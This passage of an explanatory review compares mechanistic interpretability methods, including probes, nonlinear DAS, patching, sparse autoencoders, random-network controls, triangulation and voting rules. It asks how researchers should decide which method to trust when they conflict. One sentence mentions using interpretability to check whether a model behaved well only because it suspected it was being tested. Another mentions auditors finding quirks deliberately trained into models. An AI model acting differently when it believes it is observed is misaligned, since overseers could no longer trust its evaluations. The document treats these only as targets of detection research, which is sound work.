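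The experiments went further than the proof, because flexible functions also aligned algorithms with networks that couldn't do the task. On the name task, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. A nonlinear function aligned it perfectly with Pythia models that had random weights. For the 410-million-parameter model, the nonlinear function's scores were near perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Scores for linear functions rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

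This makes linear functions look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring them. Linear functions also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so restricting DAS to rotations reduces the problem without removing it.

Agreement between a network and a hypothesis is therefore less informative when the search for it is less restricted. A network with random weights can serve as a control. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe failed on such a network, which was evidence that training had produced structure that the probe could read. But nonlinear DAS succeeded on random weights, so its success on a trained model shows very little.

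The proof guarantees only that a suitable function exists, not that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the function on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored poorly. This kind of test can expose a function that has memorised its training examples, even if the researcher doesn't know what shape the concept should have.

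## Deciding which method to trust

No method was the most reliable in all seven conflicts. A probe was the best detector of harmful intent, but how closely a dictionary feature aligned with the probe was a poor guide to whether that feature affects the model's answers. Patching showed where a model recalls facts, but hardly helped predict which layer to edit. Which method to trust therefore depends on the claim. The last column of the table covers four kinds of claim: that information is present, that the model uses it, that an edit will work, and that a detector will still work on new data.

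| Conflict | Assumptions that may be false | Test that separates them | Claim and method to prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A truth probe works, but removing its most aligned features changes few answers | The model uses what the probe reads; alignment measures a feature's contribution | Remove the whole direction, then choose features by contribution | *The model uses it:* ablation of the whole direction |
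| A learned direction moves the output more than the whole state does | A larger effect means more use; the direction works on new sentences | Change the training objective; test new kinds of sentence | *The model uses it:* whole-state patching |
| Zeros, means and resampled values rank components differently | The replacement is natural; it carries no false information | Compare with the least damaging constant; clamp later neurons to natural ranges | *The model uses it:* ablation with the least damaging constant |
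| Direct, gradient and ablation estimates differ | The output is linear in the edit; later layers do not compensate | Shrink the edit; freeze later layers | *The model uses it:* ablation, repeated with later layers frozen |
| Tracing and editing point to different layers | The best place to edit a fact is where the model recalls it; recall is local | Edit several layers; ablate components singly and together | *An edit will work:* trial edits, tested on other facts |
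| A probe finds harmful intent that dictionary features miss | The dictionary keeps the concept; few features are enough | Probe the activation, reconstruction, error and a few features on new data | *A detector will hold:* a probe on the whole activation, tested on new kinds of prompt |
| A nonlinear probe reads the Othello board and a linear one fails | The network stores the board linearly; the labels match its variables | Keep the linear probe and change the labels | *The information is present:* any probe that does much worse on a random network |

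The preference in the last column is only a default until someone runs the test in the third column. For example, whole-state patching can miss a site that the model uses if another site carries the same information.

### Matching the method to the claim

The last column follows Joshi and colleagues' recommendation to choose a method whose estimand is the quantity in the claim. They add that some uses require a more precise separation of concepts than others. Suppose an activation contains a value p for politeness and a value f for formality, and a method recovers only p + f and p − f. A classifier can still detect politeness, because the sum of the two is 2p. Someone who wants to steer the general tone can also use these directions. But pushing along either direction alone changes both politeness and formality, so the method has not isolated the direction needed to change only politeness.

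Joshi and colleagues also warn against assuming that a concept has only one direction because a probe returns only one. Two probes trained on different datasets may find different directions within the same larger subspace. Both can be right, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the results conflict or that only one direction is "real".

This rule resolves conflicts between methods that measure different things. It is less useful when both methods test the same claim, as zero and resample ablation do. The choice then depends on which method's assumptions hold.

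### Stating assumptions and testing one

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, a position paper from May 2026, want researchers to state those assumptions in advance. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a measurement to support a causal claim. For activation patching, one such condition is that the patch doesn't work through a normally dormant pathway. Lin and Liu ask authors to:

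1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence.
4. Test at least one core assumption, and say what would count against the others.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

Lin and Liu report that none of 30 interpretability papers had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, but the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as venue and year, so they would have missed any such section in the body of a paper. An audit of ten papers is better evidence because its coder also searched the main texts. None of the ten had such a section, though six discussed some of their assumptions. The audit had only one coder, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the result doesn't show how common the problem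 is.

In the larger audit, the coders agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. Lin and Liu argue that this low agreement supports their proposal, since readers evidently can't tell what papers assume. But unclear coding rules or abstracts with too little information would also produce low agreement.

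The proposal doesn't depend on the audit. A team that listed "no dormant pathways" as an assumption would have had a reason to compare its learned direction with whole-state patching before anyone else did. Its main limit is that authors can list only the assumptions they have noticed. The first Othello researchers, for example, would probably not have listed their assumption that the network tracks discs by colour. Lin and Liu also acknowledge that the section could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to check that the tests are substantive.

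### Controls with a known answer

Researchers can test a method on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on the same models with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge whether marked tokens in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

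The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest. As a further control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, and the scores fell to near chance. The scoring procedure can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but a high score doesn't show that the network learned the structure in training.

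The descriptions of features from random networks may well have been accurate, because these features tended to respond to one or a few tokens, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. A measure of this range distinguished trained networks from random ones, but it was also high for the noise control, so a wide range doesn't by itself show that a feature is abstract. Heap and colleagues conclude that description scores are insufficient evidence of learned computation, though they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Their conclusion fits Korznikov and colleagues' finding that nearly random dictionaries score well on several tests.

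The kind of random network matters too. Networks with random weights of the same typical size as the trained weights resembled the trained networks more closely than untrained networks did, so a researcher who used only an untrained network could pass this control too easily.

A positive control is a case where researchers already know what the method should find. Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data built from known features. The SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly, but only when the dictionary was large enough and the sparsity penalty was within a certain range. Liu and Chen's planted pathways are positive controls for interventions. If two methods conflict on a real network, a researcher can run both on a network with a planted mechanism of the suspected kind and see which one gives the wrong result.

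### Predicting better than a simple baseline

A method may work on planted cases and still add nothing to what a simpler method shows on ordinary ones, so researchers have to compare the two. Barez and colleagues name missing baselines and hand-picked examples as recurring problems in the field.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison on behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran language models on prompts drawn mostly from real chatbot conversations. A second model looked for odd responses and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was given a short function called randomNum(max, min) and wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, although it returns 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the parameters were renamed a and b.

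These experiments provided questions with measured answers. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and estimated the probability that a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. In other runs, the predictor could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations.
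- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the strongest dictionary features, each with a description.

None of the tools helped the predictor. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, they changed its AUROC by −0.012 to +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and every 95% interval included zero. The tools didn't help on Qwen3-8B either, or when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

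In earlier tests, the same kinds of tools had helped auditors look for quirks that researchers had trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk often appears in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever doesn't belong. The cause of an ordinary behaviour, however, is usually in the prompt, which the predictor can already read. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but rarely connected them. For edits that did change behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included an explicit statement of the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

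The result is evidence against using these three tools to explain ordinary behaviour, but not against every method in the table. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching and steering because a predictor that could intervene would come close to running the experiment itself. They did not test probes. They also selected behaviours that a simple prompt edit could explain, which favours reading the transcript.

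In a post about the study, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers says they expect interpretability to help most where such edits are hard to make, for example when checking whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence until the tools do better on cases researchers can check.

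A baseline also matters when a tool is used to suggest explanations. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. For each model and case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

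Predictive success supports using the whole-activation probe to detect harmful intent, and editing facts at a fixed early-to-middle layer rather than at the layer causal tracing selects. But predictive success can mislead when the claim is about what the model uses, as the inflated effects of learned directions show. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that practical success on one task supports conclusions about another only if it rules out internal explanations that would work on the first task but fail on the second.

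### Methods that fail in different ways

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for evaluating claims about circuits, favours no particular method and limits a claim to the strength of its weakest kind of evidence. Its *Verdicts* describes five levels of support: proposed, causally suggestive, mechanistically supported, triangulated and validated. A claim counts as triangulated only if at least two methods whose failures do not overlap support the same mechanism.

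The framework's strongest example is induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier. Researchers have studied them through attention patterns, weights, changes during training and ablation. If the ablations were off-distribution, the analysis of the weights would still hold. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4* contrasts this with patching first with mean values and then with resampled ones. Agreement between the two kinds of patching is closer to replication, because both rely on the same model of what an intervention does.

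Researchers must also report how much the methods' circuits overlap. The suggested measure is the number of components found by both methods divided by the number found by at least one. If one method finds 10 components, another finds 12, and they share 8, the overlap is 8/14, or 0.57. The 8 shared components form the "robust core", which has the strongest support.

This definition works badly when a model has backup components. If two attention heads are interchangeable and each method finds a different one, the robust core is empty even though both heads belong to the mechanism. Methods that meet the standard are also hard to find, because linear probes and SAEs share one weakness, and patching and ablation share another.

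If methods disagree about the core components, the claim drops back to the third level. That is cautious, but it doesn't help find the fault. A separate verdict, "underdetermined", is more useful because researchers who give it are asked to name the rival explanations and an experiment that would separate them. The framework's example is a circuit that completes Python documentation. The circuit may track which variable fills which role or copy from a fixed position. Testing it on prompts that move the variable should show which explanation is right.

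### Two votes to one

A researcher may have to choose an answer before anyone can run such an experiment. Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2016), in *Vindicating methodological triangulation*, treat the methods as voters. Their model is based on the work of the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who estimated the incomes of Black households in 1890s Philadelphia by comparing sources such as families' own estimates, typical wages and the appearance of the home. He was not sure which of these sources to trust.

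In this model, the researcher believes the answer given by the most methods and breaks ties at random. The alternative is to trust one method chosen at random. Suppose there are four possible answers, and one method is always right while two others guess at random. Trusting one randomly chosen method gives the right answer with probability 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4, or 8/16.

With voting, the right answer starts with one vote. With probability 7/16, at least one guesser also picks it, and it wins. With probability 6/16, the guessers pick two different wrong answers, and breaking the three-way tie at random gives the right answer a third of the time. Voting is therefore right with probability 7/16 + 2/16, or 9/16. Its advantage over trusting one method can be small. If the good method is right only a third of the time, voting succeeds in 41 of 144 cases and trusting one method succeeds in 40.

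Trpin, in *Against methodological gambling*, also follows the majority but objects to the random choice. In a tie, Trpin would withhold judgement. Let u_T be the value of believing something true, u_F the value of believing something false and u_W the value of withholding judgement. If a random choice between the tied answers is right with probability t, withholding is better when

u_W > t·u_T + (1 − t)·u_F

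In a two-way tie, t is at most 1/2, so withholding is at least as good whenever u_W is at least halfway from u_F to u_T. In a three-way tie, t is at most 1/3, so withholding can be better even when u_W is closer to u_F than to u_T.

In the example with four answers, a researcher who withholds judgement on ties is right in 7/16 of cases, wrong in 3/16 and undecided in 6/16. One who breaks ties at random is right in 9/16 and wrong in 7/16. If a true belief is worth 1, a false one −1 and no belief 0, withholding judgement has an expected value of 4/16 and choosing at random 2/16.

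Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model uses a concept at a certain layer. A probe detects the concept there and a dictionary feature tracks it, but patching the layer leaves the model's answer unchanged. If each method gets one vote, the result is two to one in favour. Heesen and colleagues would accept that the model uses the concept, and so would Trpin, because their rules differ only on ties and three votes on a yes-or-no question can't tie. They would disagree if the researcher had only the probe and the patch, or if the three methods each picked a different layer.

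Neither model fits this case well. Both assume that the methods answer the same question and that the researcher doesn't know which is best. But the probe and the feature show only that the information is readable, and only the patch tests whether the network uses it. The worked examples also assume independent errors, and Heesen and colleagues leave correlated errors to future work. The probe and the feature are computed from the same activation, so their errors may well be correlated.

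Even if all three methods tested whether the model uses the concept, what we could conclude from their vote would depend on how reliable each method is. The table assumes a 50% probability, before the vote, that the model uses the concept.

| How reliable the methods are | Probability that the model uses the concept |
|---|---|
| Each is right 80% of the time, independently | 80% |
| Each is right 80% of the time, but the probe and the feature always agree | 50% |
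| The probe and the feature are right 60% of the time and the patch 95%, all independently | 11% |

In the first row, the patch cancels one of the other votes, so the researcher is only as confident as with a single method. In the last row, the minority is probably right. Assigning 95% to a patch is justified only if the researcher has ruled out a backup that takes over when the layer changes.

Voting makes even less sense across studies that used different procedures. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because their methods were inconsistent.

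Trpin accepts that withholding judgement can do too much harm, for example when a doctor must treat a patient in intensive care before the test results agree. A researcher with access to the network can usually run another test, so waiting does less harm.

### Rules chosen after the conflict

The rules can give different answers to the same conflict. In the example above, majority voting gives "yes", matching the method to the claim gives "no", and requiring methods that fail in different ways may give no verdict. A researcher who chooses the rule after seeing the results can keep the answer they prefer and still have a respectable reason for it. Many of the people Krishna and colleagues studied did something similar when they resolved disagreements by picking a favourite method.

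Suppose each of three rules independently supports a false conclusion 20% of the time. At least one will do so in 49% of cases. Real rules overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still exceed the 20% for a single rule fixed in advance.

Researchers have similar freedom before methods conflict, whether they use sparse dictionaries or causal interventions. SAE training needs no labels, but a team that doesn't see the features it expected can change the data or the sparsity penalty and train again. A sparser dictionary tends to look more interpretable but reconstruct the activations less well, and the training objective doesn't determine which dictionary the team should trust.

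With causal interventions, researchers can search every layer, token position and subspace for a result that fits their hypothesis, and a wide enough search will find some matches by chance. They also choose the pairs of prompts, and may pick tidy examples that suit the hypothesis. Testing the result on new cases is the best safeguard, but researchers can't do this if the search has already used every relevant case.

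Registering a prediction in advance limits this freedom. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes that researchers derive a falsifiable prediction from a mechanism, register it before generating the test data, and test it blind on models they have set aside. They would then run controlled interventions and check whether the claim holds on new kinds of data.

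Researchers could treat conflicts in the same way by writing down beforehand which result will decide which claim. For a truth probe, they might plan to conclude that the model uses the direction only if removing it flips a share of answers at least ten percentage points higher than removing a random direction does. A plan can still be wrong, as both of Zavattari and colleagues' advance rules were, but its failure will be visible.

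When methods conflict in a way nobody expected, the researcher has no planned rule for deciding which to trust and has to choose one after the conflict appears. The researcher should report this and test the resulting conclusion on new prompts or another model.
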